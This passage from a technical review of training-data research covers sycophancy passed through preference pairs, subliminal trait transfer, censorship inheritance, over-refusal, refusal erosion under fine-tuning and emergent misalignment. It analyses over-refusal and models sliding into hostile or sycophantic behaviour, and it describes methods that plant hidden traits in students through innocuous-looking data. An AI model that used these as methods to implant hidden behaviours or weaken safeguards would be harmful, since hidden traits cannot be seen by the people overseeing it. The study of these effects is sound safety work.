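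Next, they ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's probe, which had worked well on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. But removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophantic agreement.

Training on random samples of the size-based pairs showed how much data the effect needs:

| Pairs | Student's rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.9 |
| 50,000 | 27.3 |
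| 75,000 | 31.1 |
| 100,000 | 33.0 |

About 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the dataset, were enough to reproduce the full effect seen in the official DPO checkpoint. The group concludes that many pairs each contribute a little to the effect. The smooth rise doesn't prove this by itself, because even if a few rare pairs caused the effect, a random sample would contain its share of them. The failed search and the failed filter are better evidence, although the filter could also have failed because the probe ranked the wrong pairs.

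When the signal is spread out like this, the practical remedy is to change which models write the answers. Blank and colleagues advise developers to draw chosen and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophantic agreement, and suggest that developers can realistically come close by having a judge choose from a large pool. This can mean giving up some benchmark performance, because the Olmo 3 team got its best benchmark average by combining size-based pairs with judged ones. An easier first step would be to run the two-turn test on the candidate teachers before generating any data.

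The evidence covers one kind of sycophancy in student models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two projects. The questions were easy enough for all 49 models, and the second reply had to be a single letter. A model that could explain its answer might defend it more often, or look up the point in dispute.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) had already found a more extreme form of hidden transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that explicitly referred to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it had before.

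Traits passed reliably from the teacher to the student only when both came from the same base model, and theory gives a reason. If two networks start with the same parameters and one is then changed slightly, training the other to imitate any of the changed network's outputs tends to move its parameters in the same direction. The numbers the teacher writes don't have to mean anything for this to happen. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a later finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the transfer depends on rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

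Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found that sharing a base model greatly helps a teacher pass a trait to a student, but isn't necessary. They trained tens of thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

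The signal could also be crude. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but at most 36% in OLMo.

In the sycophancy result, by contrast, Qwen3 teachers changed students built on Olmo and Llama base models by 15 to 25 points. Ordinary prose can carry much more information about its writer than a list of numbers can, including habits that models from different families would all pick up. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised a student's preference for the animal by up to 19 points, and the preference still transferred when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal.

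Mixing sources may weaken the transfer. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher, which fits the advice to use varied pools. But the same paper warns that adding clean data to a fixed set of tainted examples can sometimes strengthen a planted effect.

### How faint correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation that doesn't need a shared base model. It starts from an approximation. Take a system prompt $s$ (a standing instruction such as "You really love owls"), a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$. The log-probability of the response is then roughly a product of two vectors:

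$$\log P(r\mid s,p)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ stands for the instruction and $\psi(p,r)$ for the prompt with its response. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Vectors of about 10,000 entries capture much of the pattern in real models, even though the number of texts a model could write is vastly larger.

If $\varnothing$ denotes no instruction, the difference $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$ is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model. For any training example $(p,r)$, $\langle v,\psi(p,r)\rangle$ is how much the instruction would raise the log-probability of the response $r$. This value would be high for a sentence about owls and might be very slightly above or below zero for a recipe or a list of numbers.

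SFT raises the total log-probability of the $n$ responses in its data. By the approximation, this total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle\phi(\varnothing),\psi(p_i,r_i)\rangle=\Big\langle\phi(\varnothing),\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(p_i,r_i)\Big\rangle$$

Training therefore moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state, towards the sum of the example vectors. If that sum points partly along $v$, the model starts to behave as though someone had given it the instruction. This step assumes that training changes $\phi$ much more than $\psi$ and that different models have similar $\psi$, as Syla and Li (2026) state in lecture notes with the same title as the paper.

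A weak leaning towards a trait can outweigh random noise when it is repeated across many examples. Suppose each example leans towards the trait by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 examples, the leanings add up to 1, but the noise is typically around 10 and would hide them. Over 100,000 examples, the leanings add up to 1,000, while the noise is only about 316.

For preference pairs, the lean of one pair is the difference between its two answers:

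$$\Delta_i=\big\langle v,\;\psi(p_i,y_{c,i})-\psi(p_i,y_{r,i})\big\rangle$$

A developer can measure how much an instruction favors one answer over another by computing the probabilities of both answers with and without the instruction. Aden-Ali and colleagues call their method logit-linear selection. They score every pair in an ordinary preference dataset this way and train a student model on the highest-scoring pairs. In one test, the instruction was to answer in Spanish and the data contained only English. The trained student answered in Spanish without any instruction. The effects also passed to students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, using OLMo 2 1B to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000.

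This is a plausible account of what happened with Dolci. If the same two models write every size-based pair, nearly all the pairs could lean slightly the same way. Blank and colleagues tested the method on those pairs with an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced at most three points more sycophantic agreement than training on 25,000 random ones, and no more under Olmo's own training settings. They attribute this to the signal being spread so evenly that no subset has much more of it than another. Their selection may also have been poor, since it scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer and the instruction raised the starting model's rate only from 23% to 39%. The method did work on a different preference dataset. The account explains how neutral-looking pairs could teach sycophancy, but nobody has yet shown that this happened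 with Olmo.

### When censorship does not pass on

Chinese models often refuse or soften answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and many developers train on their outputs. In July 2026 the company CTGT tested whether such training passes on the censorship. For *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked each model matched questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four model judges from American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

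Across 76 pairs of political subjects, DeepSeek's answers scored 45 points higher for censorship on the Chinese subject than on its match. GPT-OSS's gap was 0.4 points before it was trained on DeepSeek's answers and −1.4 points afterward, which is not a meaningful change.

CTGT sells AI for finance and has a commercial interest in this result. The page that reports the study also advertises the company's finance model and its low cost. But CTGT has published the questions, judging instructions, code and models, so others can repeat the test. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Semafor for *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that there was much misinformation about whether such traits transfer.

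The six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers inherited little of its censorship. They each censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored in *R1dacted* (2025). But censorship passed on easily when the training data included examples of it. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

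Several differences could explain why these results don't match the sycophancy study's. CTGT's data covered one narrow subject, on which DeepSeek's answers probably differ little from any other model's. CTGT used SFT to train its students to imitate one teacher's answers, without a second teacher's for contrast, and SFT also had a much weaker effect than DPO in Blank and colleagues' experiments. The students' base model also differed from the teacher's, which rules out the strongest form of subliminal learning.

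A student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the two come from different model families and the student trains only on correct answers about unrelated subjects. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harming people to get a job done, and another to avoid it. Both copies answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then used SFT to train students from other model families on one set or the other. In a test of workplace decisions, a Granite student avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the other. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student hardly showed it.

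So narrow data, SFT and a new base model did not protect those students. Whether a trait affects everything the teacher writes may matter more. Tang and Yen had trained a general disposition into their teachers, and the two copies would have picked different words at about 2% of positions even in science answers. Censorship, by contrast, appears mainly when a question touches certain subjects. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied a comparable case, a teacher trained to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, and found that this behavior passed only weakly through the teacher's text. The main risk in using a censored teacher therefore comes from sensitive questions left in the data, though developers should also test the student for broader leanings.

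### Labels that favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain sycophancy by the raters. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a rater compares an answer $y_1$ that agrees with an answer $y_0$ that corrects it. Their measure of bias for a prompt $x$ is the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{P(y_0\text{ beats }y_1)}\right]$$

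If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and $B(x)$ is positive, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction, and light training against it will make the chat model more sycophantic. $B(x)$ can be negative even if raters choose agreement over correction most of the time. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in 90% of comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but $B(x)$ is about −0.1.

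Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user had suggested or defended something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer on the others.

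Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses, but they have not tested this.

If labels that favour agreement made the model more sycophantic, agreeing answers should tend to win when the user is wrong. To check this, Blank and colleagues had a model judge read all 260,000 Dolci pairs. In 3,761 of them, exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, and that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. When the belief was true, the endorsing answer was chosen 87.3% of the time. The labels favoured correction, but the model still became more sycophantic. No rater had compared the answers in the size-based pairs, which make up about half of the set.

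This makes a general preference for agreement an unlikely cause in Olmo's case. It is weaker evidence about how raters would label replies to a user who objects, because Dolci has almost none of those. Shapira and colleagues' explanation may well be right for models trained on human ratings of such conversations. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* suggests another possible cause, in which preference training picks up features that merely accompany the better answers. If more capable models also give in to users more often, a dataset that rewards the quality of their answers can spread their sycophancy even if no rater favours it.

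The remedies differ as well. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level before training. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. The penalty would rarely apply to Dolci's fixed pairs. It could still help in a later stage where the model writes its own replies to objections, because the habit would appear in those replies whatever had caused it.

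## What response data do to refusal and harmful compliance

Developers teach refusal deliberately, unlike the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up by accident. A model trained only to be helpful will usually help with harmful requests too, so developers add examples that show it what to decline. The resulting model can still comply with a harmful request, or it can decline a harmless one that resembles it, which is called over-refusal. Training that reduces one of these errors often increases the other.

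### How developers build safety examples

There are four basic kinds of safety example:

| Training method | Prompt | Answer to imitate or prefer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Harmful | Refusal or safe answer | |
| Demonstration | Harmless | Ordinary answer | |
| Preference pair | Harmful | Refusal or safe answer | Unsafe answer |
| Preference pair | Harmless look-alike | Helpful answer | Refusal |

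NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, covers both methods. The company took harmful prompts from four public datasets, two on dangerous subjects and two on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. It balanced these with harmless prompts. To get the demonstrations, it wrapped each harmful prompt in instructions on how to respond safely. The instructions varied by subject, and those for self-harm encouraged answers that mention a suicide helpline. A classifier then removed unsafe answers.

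For the preference pairs, NVIDIA produced the chosen answers to harmful prompts in much the same way and paired them with unsafe ones. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer was a model's ordinary reply, and the rejected one was a refusal that a model was told to write. Five open models wrote candidates for both the chosen and rejected answers. After filtering, NVIDIA randomly picked one of each for every prompt.

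Under this design, a refusal is the chosen answer when the prompt is harmful and the rejected answer when the prompt is harmless, so apologetic wording alone doesn't indicate which answer is better. The same five models wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, so a model's style is little help in telling them apart. Wording could still give away the label if refusals written on instruction sound different from the chosen refusals.

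The company used these pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, not for DPO. The benchmarks it reports for the finished model include no test of refusals, so they don't show how well the safety data worked.

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses simpler demonstrations, in which the answer to every harmful prompt is one of 20 fixed refusals, such as "I can't assist with that." The data include two harmless prompts for each harmful one. Fixed refusals are consistent and easy to produce, but they can't teach a model to point someone towards help.

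A model can also write its own demonstrations. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) took harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, had the model answer each one four times, and used an answer that was not a refusal as the demonstration, if there was one. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and this procedure kept 91% of the prompts. If refusals had been spread evenly across the prompts, it would have kept more than 99%. The procedure drops the 9% of prompts that the model refused all four times, which account for about half of its refusals.

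The same problem affects harmful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that generating one answer per prompt lost about 20% of the prompts, while a more persistent procedure lost 0.2%. Filtering a model's own answers can therefore remove the cases where the model most needs training.

### How many refusals to include, and what to balance them with

In 2023, a small amount of safety data seemed to be enough to reduce harmful compliance. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on only the general demonstrations gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety demonstrations was enough to make its answers much less harmful, and hardly changed its scores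 on general tests.

With 2,000 safety demonstrations, however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The models also learned to refuse partly on the basis of how a prompt was worded. Those trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to breaking in, more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

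*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for over-refusal. Harmful requests usually contain harmless phrases. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, might include "Can you help me" and "create a video". If those phrases appear in training mostly before refusals, the model may come to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. They trained models with the loss

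$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{harmful}}\ell(x,\text{refusal})+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}}\ell(x,\text{answer})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one demonstration and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the refusals. One Llama 3 model refused 4% of the cleaned-up prompts before training and all of them after training on refusals alone ($\alpha=1$). With $\alpha=0.2$ and general demonstrations from Alpaca as the harmless data, it still refused 71%. That fell to 45% when GPT-4o had reworded the prompts to be less like the originals.

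To fix this, the researchers used the cleaned-up prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless data. The table compares 248 of these examples with about 22,000 Alpaca examples for the same Llama 3 model. The figures are percentages, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
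| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched prompts did much better with about a ninetieth as many examples, though they led to a few more harmful answers. Over-refusal remained severe, and Xue and colleagues wrongly write that their method brought it below its starting level. The Alpaca column is also suspicious, because a model that has just trained on 22,000 ordinary answers shouldn't refuse nearly every mathematics problem. Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals with a similar number of Alpaca examples and saw no such collapse. The training settings probably exaggerate the advantage of matched prompts, though it is plausible that matched prompts do work better.

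Refusals can also spread from one subject to others. In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The share of unsafe answers on a broader set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, so the training also protected against harms it didn't cover. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, up from 2% before the training.

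Training on preference pairs involves the same trade-off. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned base models from eight families on Alpaca and then trained them on a public set of safety pairs. DPO made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but it raised over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in each pair, caused little over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

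The researchers suspect that DPO keeps pushing on pairs the model already handles well, since it starts by weighting all pairs equally. Their alternative, also called Suan, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,y_r\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

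The first term compares the two answers' current probabilities, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect from the start, and a larger $\tau$ reduces that effect further. The second term grows when the probability of either answer moves away from the reference model's, in either direction. In tests, the researchers found that Suan was nearly as safe as DPO and caused much less over-refusal. The comparison favours Suan because they tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods.

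### Whether a model learns safety better from its own answers

Training on answers from many models often helps general ability, as the experiments on OLMo 2's preference data suggested. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, argue that safety is an exception. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, gave each the same SFT, and ran DPO on pairs made for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only the source of the answers.

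Each model then received 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. A second measure counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase. The table shows both percentages, averaged over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Harmful (GPT-4o) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | 57 | 86 |
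| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 77 |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 55 | 85 |
| Best of six similar models' | Worst of the same | 28 | 63 |
| Best of eleven models' | Worst of the same | 22 | 36 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14 | 54 |

In the last three rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Models trained on their own answers gave the fewest harmful answers by GPT-4o's ratings. By the second measure, the pool of eleven did at least as well as the models' own answers for all six models, and better on average. The measures can disagree because an answer may contain no refusal phrase and still contain nothing dangerous. GPT-4o's rating is the better guide to harm, but the second measure makes the advantage of a model's own answers less certain. The study also did not test for over-refusal, so some of the safest models may simply refuse more.

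Wang and colleagues blame surface differences between the chosen and rejected answers. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple classifier could also tell the two kinds of answer apart with almost no errors. The model may have learned the writer's style and nothing about harm, as Curci and colleagues suspected of pairs from only two models.

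The researchers tried to find the cue by removing one difference at a time from the pairs with human-preferred answers. Llama 2 trained on the original pairs gave harmful answers 51% of the time. Matching the average lengths of the two answers gave 49%, cleaning up the formatting gave 60%, and matching their relevance gave 53%. None of these differences alone was the cause, so the explanation remains unproven.

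Much of the damage may have a simpler cause, which is that nobody checked whether the rejected answers in the first three rows of the table were unsafe. All six models had already learned from 50,000 safety demonstrations, so some of their own answers were probably refusals, and rejecting those would train the model to refuse less. The reward model used in the other rows would have caught many of these mistakes. The fairest comparison is therefore between the model's own answers and the pool of eleven, which differ by eight points rather than forty.

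Variety made almost no difference to general ability in this study. The researchers repeated the experiment with 10,000 general prompts, and each model's average score on five standard tests varied by no more than about two points between answer sources. A developer could reasonably use varied answers for general prompts and the model's own answers for safety prompts, but should test the result for over-refusal. Another option is NVIDIA's method of building pairs, which uses several models and checks every answer.

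### How later training weakens refusals

Developers and users often train a chat model further after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can undo some of the safety training even when the new data is harmless. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction sets such as Alpaca made chat models comply with more harmful requests, though a few dozen openly harmful examples increased compliance far more.

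*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that the damage grows with the share of harmful examples. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K mathematics problems, and replaced some of them with harmful demonstrations.

| Share of harmful examples | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 41.1 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 39.9 |
| 30% | 57.3 | 39.1 |
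| 50% | 71.3 | 37.1 |

With 10% harmful examples, mathematics accuracy fell by only about a point, so a developer who tested only mathematics could easily miss the change in harmful compliance. Training on the harmless problems alone did little damage here, with a harmful score of only 2.2 afterward.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that harmless data weakened refusal much more. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback's general-purpose pairs. The share of harmful prompts the model refused fell by 32 percentage points, averaged over three sets of prompts. When they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the share fell by 17 points.

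The arithmetic task neither rewards nor penalises refusing harmful requests, so the drop in refusals must be a side effect of changes to parameters that also control refusal. Harmful examples in the data, such as the pairs that led models trained on Dolci to comply with harmful requests, are only one possible cause of such a drop, and filtering them out won't prevent this side effect. Developers need to test refusals again after every later stage of training, including stages unrelated to safety.

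Training on narrow data can also cause misbehaviour far outside the subject of that data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model still refused many direct requests for harm, so emergent misalignment is different from losing the ability to refuse.

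The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, even though the answers contained the same kind of code. So learning to write insecure code was not enough to make the model hostile. What the model learned from the answers also depended on the prompts, which a developer could miss by reviewing the answers alone.

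### How the end of base training affects refusals

Lu and colleagues tested whether the last text used in a model's base training affects how well its refusals persist. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, then applied identical SFT and DPO to all six. One copy trained on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

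After SFT, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then measured how much refusal each lost during DPO:

$$E=R_{\text{SFT}}-R_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses after each stage.

| Harmful prompts | Loss after web text | Loss after safety text |
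|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe part) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety copy started with no more refusals than the web copy but kept more of them. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic, it lost 6 points and the web copy lost 17, although both learned the task equally well. None of the other four kinds of text protected refusals consistently. One of them, writing about how AI models should behave, contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so the safety copy was probably not just memorising refusals.

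The safety text had to come last. The model lost 51 points on XSTest when the safety text came before 500 million tokens of web text, compared with 35 when it came after. The effect also appeared in a Pythia model, although the copies being compared did not start out equal.

It is less clear that developers should use this. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general tests. The two copies differed at most weakly when a classifier rated the harm in their answers rather than counting refusals. The safety text seems to have done more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than an ability to recognise danger.

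The protection also shrank as the safety text became a smaller share of training. It was 9 points when the text made up about 1% of base training, but half a point when the researchers started from a checkpoint already trained on four trillion tokens. Reaching 1% at that scale would take about 40 billion tokens, and this collection has only 219 million unique tokens.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained identically except for the random seed can differ in robustness.

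### Recording why one answer beat another

If a model refuses too much, its developer may want to know which preference labels caused this. A model judge usually records only its verdict, and sometimes a short reason. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested a procedure that also records the steps leading to the verdict.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in a form about each prompt and its answers. The form records the prompt's subject, whether the prompt mentions study, history or fiction, and whether it asks for a method or ordered steps. It also records whether each answer refuses, gives useful information, adds warnings or points to sources of help. Eight fixed rules then assign each answer one of five verdicts based on the form. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified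 refusal and harmful compliance. The answer with the better verdict becomes the chosen one.

Suppose a user writes, "For my chemistry class, explain why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together." The form should record a sensitive subject, a study context and no request for a method. An explanation then counts as helpful and a refusal as unjustified. If the language model wrongly records a request for a method, the label flips, and the explanation counts as harmful and the refusal as justified. Because the form is stored, a developer can find the wrong entry and recompute the label without running the language model again.

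In an earlier version of the procedure, the model read the prompt separately for each answer. The stored forms showed that in 291 of 481 pairs, it had described the same prompt differently for the two answers. Lyu and Rahmani therefore had it read each prompt only once. This left 465 pairs with a clear preference and reversed the labels of 65 of them.

They trained Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the new labels and, separately, on the original ones. They also compared the new labels with those from Llama 3.3 70B acting as an ordinary judge. The two sets differed on 93 of the 443 pairs for which the judge had a clear preference. The table shows average refusal rates over five training runs.

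| Labels | Pairs | Harmless look-alikes refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 45.2 | 86.1 |
| One reading per prompt | 465 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| Separate readings (original) | 465 | 43.8 | 84.7 |
| One reading per prompt | 443 | 40.5 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary judge | 443 | 45.6 | 84.8 |

Labels made by reading each prompt once led to three points less over-refusal than the original labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. They also led to five points less over-refusal than the judge's labels, but this comparison is less fair to the judge because the pairs were selected using the rules. The refusal counts don't measure whether the answers were helpful or safe.

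To check the labels the model recorded on the forms, the researchers compared them with the majority view of six people on 200 prompts. The labels always matched that view on whether a prompt was fiction, but only 76% of the time on whether it asked for ordered steps. In all 43 errors on that question, the model recorded a request for steps that most people didn't see. On a sensitive subject, that error can make a helpful answer count as harmful and so favour a refusal.

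The model also failed to fill in the form for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and instead wrote a refusal or a message of support. If a developer drops such prompts, the preference data will have gaps on a subject where the choice of answer matters a great deal.
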